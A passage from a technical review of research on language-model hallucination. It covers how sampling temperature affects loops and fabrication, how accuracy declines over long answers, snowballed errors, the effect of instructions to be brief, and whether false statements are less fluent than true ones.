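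Researchers could test how reliable the sign is by comparing claims that come just before a loop with claims at the same position in answers that do not loop. The two sets of answers would have to match in model, question difficulty and length, because errors may become more common later in an answer whether or not it ends in a loop.

The absence of a loop is also only weak evidence that an answer is correct. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "committed failure", in which a model locks onto an incorrect line of reasoning early. Such a model could then write an orderly solution that reaches the wrong answer.

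## Does the sampling temperature trade broken text for false statements?

Whether raising the temperature trades broken text for false statements depends on the task. When Ivgi and colleagues asked models to list facts from memory, a higher temperature reduced repetition but increased hallucinations. When models answer questions about supplied documents, a temperature of 1 prevents many of the loops that occur at 0 and has little consistent effect on how often they invent answers. Well above 1, models produce gibberish instead of loops, and wrong answers become more common.

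### From scores to words

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here z is a token's logit, T is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and has only three options: Canberra with a logit of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 2, the software halves the logits first, and the probabilities become about 51%, 31% and 19%. The chance of naming the wrong city rises from about a third to nearly a half.

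A real vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them absurd at any given point. Suppose that at temperature 1 the best token has a probability of 90% and 100,000 others share the remaining 10% equally. At temperature 2, the best token's probability falls to about 1%, so the software almost always picks an absurd one.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, is meant to prevent this by keeping only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. With p at 0.9, it would keep one token in this example at temperature 1. But most software applies the temperature before this cutoff, so at temperature 2 it would keep about 90,000 tokens. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues measured this in ten models in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), and found that the median number of tokens kept rose from 2 to about 90,000.

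### The trade-off in earlier research

Holtzman and colleagues found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that greedy decoding (temperature 0) tends to produce loops, and they proposed nucleus sampling partly to reduce this repetition. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a paper about models that transcribe scanned pages, explains that each time a phrase repeats, the model gives a higher probability to repeating it again.

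Lee, Ping and colleagues then argued in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) that the randomness of nucleus sampling makes text less accurate. A sentence can begin in many ways, but its later words often have to complete a particular fact. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers p with each token and resets it at the start of the next sentence:

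p at token t = the larger of ω and p × λᵗ⁻¹

If p and λ are both 0.9 and the floor ω is 0.3, the software draws from the top 90% of the probability at the first token but only the top 35% at the tenth. This method produced fewer factual errors than ordinary nucleus sampling and less repetition than greedy decoding. The models tested were older ones that continued a text instead of answering questions, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

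### Documents made from an answer key

The largest recent study is Roig (2026), *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which processed 172 billion tokens. It covers 35 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. All 35 answered questions about sets of documents totalling 32,000 tokens, 26 also answered questions about sets of 128,000 tokens, and 11 about sets of 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each temperature of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

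Roig (2026) introduced the method in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. Software fills a database with invented people, properties and companies, then uses templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. This replaces collecting documents and paying people to work out the answers. The documents agree with each other, and an agent who closes a lease may also appear in a sales report and an evaluation. Because the database contains every fact, software can mark the answers without a human or a language model as judge. The documents are also new, so models can't have memorised them in training.

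Some questions ask for one fact, such as the monthly rent in a lease, and others require the model to combine facts from several documents. A third group tests fabrication by asking about people or details that don't appear in the documents, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct replies to these questions are "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent. The fabrication rate is the error rate on this group.

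At 32,000 tokens and its best settings, GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%, and the median model's rate was about 25%. No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. The choice of model mattered far more than the temperature. For instance, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts in the documents almost equally well (91% and 90%), but their lowest fabrication rates were 3% and 50%.

### Did a higher temperature reduce fabrication?

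Roig compared temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%). Fabrication was lowest at one of the higher temperatures in 48 (53%) and at temperature 0 in the other 42. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination "for the majority of models".

That conclusion is too strong. A margin of 48 to 42 is thin, and the 90 configurations are not independent, because the same model can appear several times. The 48 also combines three temperatures, while the 42 is for temperature 0 alone. If temperature had no effect, 0 would come first in roughly a quarter of the configurations, or about 22. It came first in 42, while the three higher temperatures averaged 16 each. Part of this lead might be luck, because the eight runs at temperature 0 are nearly identical and so even out chance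 less than eight varied runs would. Still, if a developer had to use one of the four temperatures for every model, these counts would favour 0.

The differences were also small. In the results for 32,000 tokens, switching each model from its most accurate settings to its least fabricating ones lowered the fabrication rate by at most 3.5 percentage points, and by 0.2 points for the median model. By comparison, Qwen3 235B's fabrication rate at temperature 0 differed by 2.4 points between two servers of the same type (24.0% and 21.6%).

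The paper lists fabrication rates at each temperature only for DeepSeek V3.1. The model's rate rose with temperature, from 6.35% to 8.43% at 32,000 tokens on Nvidia hardware and from 7.71% to 9.79% at 128,000 tokens on AMD hardware.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and may benefit from demand for this kind of testing. According to the paper, nobody has replicated the findings with a different test, and generative AI made the tables from the raw data before people reviewed them. The tables contain some inconsistencies. For example, GLM 4.5's fabrication rate at its most accurate settings is 1.88% in one table and 1.29% in another.

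### Did it prevent loops?

Temperature had a much clearer effect on loops. Roig measured coherence loss as the share of responses that reached the length limit without finishing. This share was close to zero for most models at 32,000 tokens but rose with longer documents. The table gives the rates for the ten models with the largest effects, along with each model's lowest fabrication rate at the same document length (all in percent).

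| Model and document length | Loops at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.7 | At 1 | Lowest fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 | 32.15 |
| Qwen3 4B 2507, 200K | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 | 26.02 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny, 128K | 5.07 | 4.02 | 2.21 | 0.33 | 85.76 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 | 69.53 |
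| Llama 3.2 3B, 32K | 3.23 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 0.20 | 42.29 |
| MiniMax M2.1, 128K | 2.96 | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 9.72 |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 46.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 128K | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 0.05 | 28.33 |
| Qwen3 235B, 128K | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 22.08 |

All ten models looped less at temperature 1 than at 0, and in eight of them the rate fell with each increase in temperature. GLM 4.7 had the largest relative drop, looping about 48 times as often at 0 as at 1, but its rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B looped about 7 times as often at 0 as at 1, but its rate fell by 12 points, which would matter more to its users.

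Models that looped more did not clearly fabricate more. The rank correlation between loops at temperature 0 and the lowest fabrication rate is about 0.2, which is negligible with ten models. Qwen3 Next looped more than GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens but had about a seventh of its fabrication rate. These comparisons are between different models. To find out whether raising the temperature reduces loops but increases fabrication within one model, researchers would need both rates at each temperature.

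### How does a loop count when the right answer is "Unknown"?

Another weakness of the fabrication results is that Roig does not state how the software scored answers that reached the length limit. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about people who don't exist. At temperature 0, it loops on 14, invents an answer to 26 and correctly replies "Unknown" to 60. At temperature 1, it loops on 2, invents an answer to 30 and gets 68 right.

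| Treatment of loops | Fabrication at 0 | Fabrication at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as fabrication | 40% | 32% |
| Removed | 30% | 31% |
| Counted as not fabricated | 26% | 30% |

Depending on the rule, a higher temperature reduces fabrication, leaves it almost unchanged or increases it.

The published results suggest that loops probably counted as fabrication. In Roig's earlier study, the share of correct replies to these questions and the hallucination rate add up to 100% for every model, so there was no third category for broken answers. The later study defines fabrication as the error rate. Under that definition, an answer that loops before reaching "Unknown" would be an error, unless the software discarded it as unscorable. If loops did count, some of the apparent benefit of higher temperatures at 128,000 and 200,000 tokens would come from fewer loops rather than fewer invented answers.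 The loop rates cover all the questions together, so readers can't subtract them from the fabrication rates. Roig has promised to release the raw answers, which would show whether loops counted.

### Weak models that fabricated less

Fabrication usually rose with document length, but it fell for some weak models. As document length increased from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Granite 4.0 H Small's lowest fabrication rate fell from 43% to 34%, while its best accuracy dropped from 54% to 44%. Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell from 40% to 32%, and its accuracy also dropped from 54% to 44%.

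These models may have answered "Unknown" more often, including when the documents contained the answer. The scoring rewards this. Roig's reported averages imply that questions with no answer made up about a third of the test at 32,000 tokens. A program that replied "Unknown" to every question would therefore have a fabrication rate of 0% and an overall accuracy of about 34%, which is higher than the accuracy of two of the 35 models.

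The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, fits this explanation. Its lowest fabrication rate fell from 47% to 28%. Roig writes that it also lost accuracy, but the table shows its accuracy rising from 25% to 29%. If the mix of questions stayed the same, the drop in fabrication alone should have raised accuracy by about 6.5 points. It rose by only 3.8, so the model must have done worse on questions that had answers. To confirm the explanation, someone would need to count how often these models wrongly replied "Unknown".

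Fabrication can also rise sharply as accuracy falls. From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6's accuracy fell from 93% to 38%, and its lowest fabrication rate rose from 7% to 70%.

### Above temperature 1

Roig tested no temperature above 1. In November 2026, Roush and colleagues reported tests of 29 open-weight models on various tasks, at temperatures that usually went up to 1.5 or 2. In one experiment, ten models wrote stories of 16,000 tokens, and a language model scored sections of the text from 1 to 10. The experiment compared nucleus sampling with several other sampling rules, including top-nσ, which keeps the tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit. Raising the temperature shrinks the standard deviation and the gaps between logits by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

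| Rule and temperature | Stories that ended in a loop | Score of the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, 1 | 95% | 5.2 |
| Top-p, 1.5 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Top-p, 2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Top-nσ, 1 | 100% | 5.2 |
| Top-nσ, 1.5 | 90% | 5.2 |
| Top-nσ, 2 | 71% | 5.1 |

With top-p sampling, raising the temperature eliminated loops only by turning the text into word salad from the start. Counting only loops would have made the higher temperature look like a complete fix. The loop rates are so high partly because the models could not stop writing. When they could stop and the researchers asked them to continue, top-p's loop rate at temperature 1 was 50%.

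To check that the extra tokens were the cause, Roush and colleagues chose the set of permitted tokens at temperature 1 and applied the higher temperature only within that set. With three of the five rules they tested this way, the text kept its quality up to temperature 3. Top-p improved only partly because, even at temperature 1, its set included many poor tokens whenever the model was uncertain.

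Stories contain few facts to check, but another experiment comes closer to measuring false statements. The researchers hid 16 labelled values in novels of between 8,000 and a million tokens and asked models to retrieve them. With top-p, models found 91% of the values at temperature 1 and 82% at 1.5. With top-nσ, they found about 92% or 93% at both temperatures. The damage was greatest in the longest texts, where models at temperature 1.5 found 59% with top-p and 75% with top-nσ. Roush and colleagues suggest that longer texts make a model less certain of the answer, and that top-p then lets this uncertainty produce wrong digits. The test accepts only exact matches, so some failures may have been garbled replies rather than plausible wrong numbers.

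*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) found a similar pattern in 13 models. Rules that exclude improbable tokens improved accuracy only when a high temperature had already reduced it. In those cases, lowering the temperature recovered most of the lost accuracy just as well.

### Why the results differ

Whether a higher temperature leads to more false statements depends partly on which answer the model already favours. Suppose a model asked about a nonexistent tenant gives "Unknown" a probability of 60% and one invented name 40%. At temperature 0 it never fabricates, and at temperature 1 it fabricates 40% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, it always fabricates at 0 and fabricates 60% of the time at 1. A test with both kinds of question could therefore show almost no overall change, which would fit Roig's nearly even split.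 The calculation also suggests that raising the temperature should increase fabrication more in models that usually decline correctly, and DeepSeek V3.1's results are consistent with that.

Lists written from memory, like those in Ivgi and colleagues' study, are different, because an item that breaks a loop is likely to be false once the true answers have run out. When a question is about documents, the documents often contain the answer, and "Unknown" is an acceptable reply when they don't.

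In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano tailor 25 synthetic résumés to job advertisements. Software looked for additions that could not be right, such as a programming tool in a job that ended before the tool existed. Without safeguards, it found 2.48 hallucinations per résumé at temperature 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1. With safeguards, the figure rose from 0.12 at temperature 0 to 0.24 at 1, but this was an increase from only three hallucinations to six in total. Results varied so much between résumés that neither trend is reliable.

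The range of temperatures matters too. Between 0 and 1, improbable tokens usually stay improbable, so temperature mainly varies the choice among plausible ones. At 1.5 or 2, top-p can admit most of the vocabulary. A finding that temperatures up to 1 do little harm therefore doesn't establish that 1.5 is safe, and the temperature that becomes harmful differs between models. Gemma 4 31B, for example, solved about as many programming tasks with top-p at a temperature of 1.5 as with the other sampling rules, apparently because its probabilities stay concentrated on a few tokens.

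Finally, a small chance of error at each token adds up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a serious mistake, an answer of 10 tokens has a 99% chance of avoiding one, but an answer of 2,000 tokens has only a 14% chance. Roig's questions often ask for just a name or a number, so they test high temperatures where there are the fewest opportunities for error. When Roush and colleagues had models continue novels, the length of the supplied text made no consistent difference to how much a poor sampling rule lowered the quality of the writing. In the retrieval test, however, the loss of accuracy was greater with longer texts.

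## Do long, clipped or garbled answers contain more false claims?

Long answers usually contain a higher share of false claims than short ones, mostly because a model gives the facts it can state most reliably first and has few left for the rest of the answer. But asking for a brief answer can make a model more likely to accept a false premise in the question. There is much less evidence about garbled or otherwise broken answers.

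### Where a biography starts to go wrong

When models list answers from memory, the true ones tend to come before the invented ones. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, found a similar order in ordinary prose. They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 write biographies of 500 people and used a version of FActScore to label each atomic claim as true or false. To measure semantic drift, the slide from true to false claims, their software tries every point k at which a text could be split in two and calculates

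score at k = ½ × (true share of the claims before k + false share of the claims after k)

The highest result is the text's drift score, and the split that produces it is the drift point. Suppose a biography makes ten claims in this order, with T for true and F for false:

T T T F T T F F F F

The best split comes after the sixth claim. Five of the first six claims are true (83%) and all four later claims are false (100%), so the drift score is 0.92. If the same labels came in reverse order, the score would be only 0.29, although half the claims would still be true.

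A text can also score fairly high without drifting. If ten claims alternate between true and false, starting with a true one, a split after the first claim gives 0.78, because the first claim is true and five of the other nine are false. Requiring at least three claims on each side lowers this to 0.62. The Llama biographies' average score of 0.78 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but 45% of them scored above 0.75 even with at least three claims on each side. Spataru and colleagues also shuffled the labels of high-scoring biographies 1,000 times each and rarely got such high scores. They give the average probability of doing so as below 0.02 in one place and below 0.02% in another, but either figure makes chance an unlikely explanation.

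The errors began early. Fewer than 7% of the biographies opened with ten true claims in a row, and in 37% the drift point came within the first tenth of the claims. Precision rose from 35% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 45% for the largest, but the drift score barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.78. GPT-4 had a precision of 54% and a drift score of 0.78.

Spataru and colleagues define semantic drift as a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truth, so their score partly measures incoherence. In one of their examples, a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea mentions that Mariah Carey is a singer, which is true but counts as false because it is irrelevant. Another biography, of Queen Suthida of Thailand, repeats short sentences calling her a former model, a former beauty queen, a former Miss Thailand, a former Miss Universe and a former Miss World, and nearly every sentence adds a new false claim.

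### What stopping early gains and loses

If the errors are concentrated near the end, cutting the text short should remove more false claims than true ones. Spataru and colleagues tried several ways of deciding when to stop:

| When the biography ends | Claims per biography | Precision | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the usual length limit | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| At the drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |
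| When the end marker is among the 5 most probable tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| When the end marker is among the 10 most probable tokens | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| When the text begins to differ from other drafts | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% |

The full biographies contained about 20 true and 24 false claims on average. Stopping at the drift point left about 8 true and 2 false claims. No chatbot could use this method, because finding the drift point requires knowing which claims are false, but it gives a rough upper limit for the other methods.

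The best practical method in the table compares each sentence with three other drafts of the same biography and stops when the mismatch has grown by more than half since the first sentence. It raised precision by 23 points but lost more than half of the true claims. That loss might be acceptable for medical advice, where a false statement can do more harm than a missing one, but not for somebody who wants a full account.

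A model can also become more accurate without writing much less. When Spataru and colleagues generated five versions of each sentence and kept the one that best matched other drafts, precision rose to 53% with 40 claims per biography. When the model instead consulted a question-answering program once, precision stayed at 44%, partly because the model couldn't handle the program's mistakes.

### Is length itself the cause?

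A long answer could contain more false claims because the model builds on its own mistakes, has more earlier text to process, or has run out of facts it can reliably state. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested these explanations on GPT-4o, a more accurate model than Llama 2.

The first experiment used generated biographies of 183 people, with requested lengths from 100 to 500 words. Software checked each claim against Wikipedia, then searched Google for those Wikipedia did not support. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

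These drops in precision are small, but the longer biographies contain many more false claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one (5 × 9.5 ÷ 5.5 = 8.6) and nearly five times as many supported claims. About 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words are supported, so the added text is only slightly less reliable than the first 100 words.

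To test whether mistakes spread, Zhao and colleagues put errors into the first sentence of biographies and had GPT-4o continue them. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The altered first sentences had a precision of 83%, compared with 97% for the originals. The precision of the remaining text was almost the same, at 91.2% after an altered opening and 90.8% after an original one. In unaltered biographies, a claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the claim just before it was unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no clear link with earlier claims.

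Earlier text did not lower accuracy either. GPT-4o wrote 200 words about a person's career, following 100 to 500 words about the same person's early or personal life. The precision of the career section stayed between 92% and 93%.

Precision was lower when the model had to write more about one subject. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same subjects at the same total length. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each answer stayed on one subject and 88.3% when it covered two. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that longer answers contain errors mainly because the model runs out of knowledge about the subject.

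That is the best of the three explanations, though what GPT-4o knew was inferred from its mistakes and not measured separately. The required word count also forced the model to keep writing. There may not be 400 words' worth of facts about a poorly documented childhood, and a model that was free to stop might have written 150. A stricter test would first ask the model about each fact separately, then check whether errors begin when the known facts run out. The three explanations have been compared only on biographies and with only one model.

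### False support for a false answer

A wrong answer to a question often needs a false explanation to support it, whereas a wrong birth date and an invented film are unrelated errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) studied this with 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third of them asked whether a number was prime, and the right answer was always yes. The rest asked whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a particular college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities, and the right answer was always no.

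When asked whether 9,677 was prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave its factors as 13 and 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a separate conversation, the model correctly rejected 13 as a factor. Zhang and colleagues call this a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim that supports an earlier mistake, but which the same model can identify as false when asked about it alone.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that these problems require several steps of reasoning, which a model cannot complete before its first word. The model therefore commits itself too early, then writes an explanation to match. They report these averages over the three sets of questions:

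| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with false support that the model rejected separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 94% |

The last column is a share of the wrong answers, not of all questions. For GPT-4, about 72% of all answers contained snowballed hallucinations. The recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because the right reply to the follow-up question was always "no". A model that tended to answer "no" to everything would appear to recognise its errors without knowing the facts. That tendency could explain some of the results for prime numbers, where the original mistake was also "no", but not the original mistakes about senators and flights, where the models had wrongly answered "yes".

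More random sampling did not help, and error rates stayed about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 0.9. Asking the models to think step by step reduced average error rates from 60% to 9% for GPT-3.5 and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4, but left Llama 2 at 67%. When Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into one question, both GPT models again got more than half of them wrong, even with the step-by-step instruction. Reasoning models now write out their working by default, so these error rates are mainly of historical interest.

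Staying consistent with an error can produce further errors, so a model that breaks off to correct itself may be less coherent but more truthful. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime, then invented two factors to support that answer. If it had written "No. But 9,677 has no smaller factors except 1, so it is prime", it would have contradicted itself but made only one false claim. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 correct itself this way in a few cases and recommend training models to do it more often.

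This also explains why Zhao and colleagues found that errors spread so little. Harrison Ford's career doesn't depend on his exact birthday, but a model that says a number isn't prime practically has to name a factor. Whether an error spreads depends on how much later claims have to agree with it, which may also be why models in HalluHard sometimes reused a faulty reference in later turns.

### Brief answers to misleading questions

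Even if longer answers contain a higher share of errors, asking for short ones can also lead to errors. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found this with *Phare*, a benchmark from Giskard, which sells tools for testing AI systems. Part of the benchmark uses questions based on satirical articles and misleading online posts in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model answered Italy and described a secret agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

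Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models, none of them reasoning models. Each model answered about 876 of these questions, roughly half with neutral instructions and half with instructions to answer briefly. Three language models then voted on whether each reply presented the satire as fact. Instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with a drop of up to 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o and all three Claude models tested. The other six, among them GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant difference.

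These scores do not measure how often models make false assertions. Some of the questions were sensible but paired with a satirical answer. One asked for the second most common cause of death in the United States, and the satirical answer was yoga. The judges accepted any reply to these questions that did not repeat the joke, even if it was wrong. The scores also count a bad answer once, however many false claims it contains. Suppose a model accepts the premise of 30 out of 100 questions when it can write freely, and makes five false claims each time. When it has to be brief, it accepts 40 premises but makes only one false claim each time. The brief model gives more misleading answers, but the total number of false claims falls from 150 to 40.

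Giskard's explanation, given in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), is that a good rebuttal has to acknowledge the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information, and a brief answer leaves no room for this. On this account, the model can give only a short falsehood or a reply that seems unhelpful.

Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "None" would have been a correct answer to the question about elite units and is as short as "Italy". The instruction may instead encourage the model to supply a name without checking the question's premise. Researchers could test this by keeping the same word limit and telling the model to reply "false premise" when a question has one. If the harm disappeared, the form of the expected answer would matter more than the lack of space.

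Later results also make the explanation less certain. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) extended the tests to reasoning models, which can reason about a premise at length before giving a short answer. These models were better at rejecting false claims that users stated openly, but no better at noticing subtle false premises. The new tests did not repeat the comparison of brief and neutral instructions, so the earlier 2025 finding may not apply to current models.

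Models also differ in how much they shorten their answers when asked to be brief. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), an instruction to be brief shortened the median response of large models by 60%, from 197 to 78 tokens, but the responses of small models by only 15%. Some of Phare's six unaffected models might likewise have cut their answers less. The 2026 tests used ordinary science, arithmetic and reading questions, which have right answers, so they don't directly test Dora's explanation.

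A brief answer can be coherent. "Italy" is a sentence fragment, but it fits the question and makes a clear assertion. "Italy would, because the units of" breaks off before the reader can tell what the claim would have been. Phare's results concern brief answers of the first kind, so they are not evidence that broken text is less truthful.

### Unfinished sentences and unreadable working

Software that extracts claims can add meaning to unfinished sentences as well as to gibberish. Spataru and colleagues limited each biography to 500 tokens and deleted any sentence cut off by the limit, because their software invented facts from such sentences. For example, given "In 1911 Amundsen led the first expedition to reach the", such software might add "North Pole" and then mark the claim as false.

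A false claim invented by the extraction software can badly distort the score of a short answer, though it makes little difference to a biography with 44 claims. If four of an answer's five claims are true, one added false claim lowers its precision from 80% to 67%. A study that compared complete and fragmented answers could therefore find more "hallucinations" in the fragments even if the model was equally truthful in both.

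A reasoning model can produce garbled working and still give a clear final answer. Unreadable working might mean that the calculation has failed, or that the model is using a shorthand people can't follow. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the working matters, since writing out the steps prevented most of GPT-4's errors. But they did not rate how readable the steps were, so their results don't show whether garbled working would have helped as much.

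To test whether messy working causes wrong answers, researchers would need to have people rate how readable the working is without seeing the final answer, then compare the accuracy of clear and messy attempts at the same problem. Comparing different problems could mislead, because hard problems could produce both messier working and more wrong answers even if the mess did no harm. Researchers could also replace the unreadable passages with random text of the same length before the model answers. If accuracy fell, the original passages must have been useful.

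A model's working can contain false claims whether or not its final answer is correct. In one of the flight problems, GPT-3.5 wrote in a readable step that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two. Researchers who count false assertions therefore have to decide whether to include the working, which many users never read.

### An experiment on fragmentation

None of these studies isolates the effect of fragmentation on false assertions. Zhao and colleagues varied the length and subject of an answer, Spataru and colleagues cut answers short, and Le Jeune and colleagues asked for brief ones. Each change affects how many facts the model has to supply or what kind of reply it produces.

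Zhao and colleagues' test with altered first sentences could be adapted to fill this gap. Researchers would write four openings for each biography, containing the same facts about the same person:

| | True opening | False opening |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences | Harrison Ford is an American actor. He was born in 1942. | Harrison Ford is an American actor. He was born in 1943. |
| Fragments | Harrison Ford. American, an actor. Born, 1942, he. | Harrison Ford. American, an actor. Born, 1943, he. |

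The model would continue from each opening for a fixed number of words, and the researchers would check only the new text. They would first have to confirm that the fragmented openings led to more fragmented continuations, since a good model may return to normal prose. People who didn't know which opening the model had received would extract the claims for the fact-checkers, without counting unfinished statements.

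The results should include both the share of claims that are false and the number of claims per answer, since fragmented continuations may make fewer claims. The false openings would also show whether broken text makes a model more or less likely to stay consistent with an error.

Such an experiment would not need to be very large. If claims were independent, about 1,600 in each condition would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 9% to 12%. Errors tend to cluster within answers, so it would need more than that. But the 183 biographies in Zhao and colleagues' comparison contained around 11,000 claims after the first sentence in each condition, which leaves plenty of margin for clustering.

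Even a clear result would only show whether writing in fragments causes false claims. Fragments that a model writes without being asked to could still be a warning sign if they share a cause with the false claims. To test that, researchers would need to compare such answers with complete answers from the same model to the same questions.

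## Are false statements less fluent or less coherent than true ones?

False statements from language models are mostly fluent, and no study covered here has found them to be clearly less coherent than true ones. Some researchers argue that hallucination is the opposite of incoherence, but the evidence for that is also weak. In machine translation, where both kinds of failure occur, a repetitive loop is a very good sign of an error, but the absence of loops is almost no evidence that a translation is correct.

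### The case that hallucination is the opposite of incoherence

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, call transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, "coherence engines" for four reasons. A model writes by adding one token after another, whether or not it has anything true to add. Its attention mechanism relates each token to the earlier text, which favours continuations that fit it. Training rewards text for resembling human writing rather than for being true. Later training rewards polished, complete answers over refusals.

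Ackermann and Emanuilov give the example of a request to explain how Galileo's lessons about celestial motion influenced Aristotle. A model may describe Galileo's telescope shaping Aristotle's view of the heavens, which fits the theme, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. The same model will often get the two men's dates right when asked for them directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that today's leading models are less likely to make this mistake, but expect similar ones elsewhere.

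This explains well why false statements are fluent, but not why they would be more fluent than true ones, since the same four pressures act on every sentence a model writes. Ackermann and Emanuilov also overstate how strong the pressures are. They write that a model has no option to decline, but "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions. They would call this a filter laid over the architecture, and it may be one, but users see the filtered answers. The pressures don't guarantee coherence either, since reasoning models can get stuck in loops.

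The thesis is also partly true by definition. Ackermann and Emanuilov define hallucination as the generation of "fluent but ungrounded continuations", so under their definition a hallucination cannot be disfluent. Definitions that include nonsensical text have the opposite bias. To test whether falsehoods are more coherent, researchers need to label statements as true or false without regard to style, then score the coherence of both groups.

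### Are false replies more like stories?

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, come closest to this. They report that hallucinated replies in conversations are more like stories than true ones, and also more coherent. To measure "narrativity", they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or not. A reply's score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the classifier gives to its being a story. These are the averages for three existing sets of replies:

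| Dataset | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models, including GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote the false ones | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

Sui and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance that a reply is fully or partly hallucinated from its narrativity:

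chance of hallucination = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.368 + 0.631 × narrativity))

A reply that scores 0.518, the average for FaithDial's true replies, has a 66.7% chance of being hallucinated. At 0.620, the average for its hallucinated replies, the chance is 68.1%. Going from the lowest possible score to the highest raises it only from 59% to 73%. The effect is statistically significant because there are 43,842 replies, but the score would be almost useless for spotting a false reply.

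The formula probably understates the relationship, though. According to the paper, the regression covers FaithDial and BEGIN, but 43,842 is the total number of replies in all three datasets. FaithDial has the least story-like replies on average and by far the largest share of hallucinations (87%, compared with 50% in HaluEval). Within FaithDial, hallucinated and true replies differ by more than half a standard deviation, and pooling the datasets hides some of that difference.

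The way FaithDial's replies were labelled could explain that gap. The labels record whether a supplied text supports a reply, so a personal anecdote would tend to score high for narrativity and also count as a hallucination, even if it happened. The "true" group includes replies that the annotators called generic or uncooperative, such as "That's interesting!", which tells no story and makes no claim that could be false. People also wrote these replies, so the results are better evidence of how people chat than of how models go wrong.

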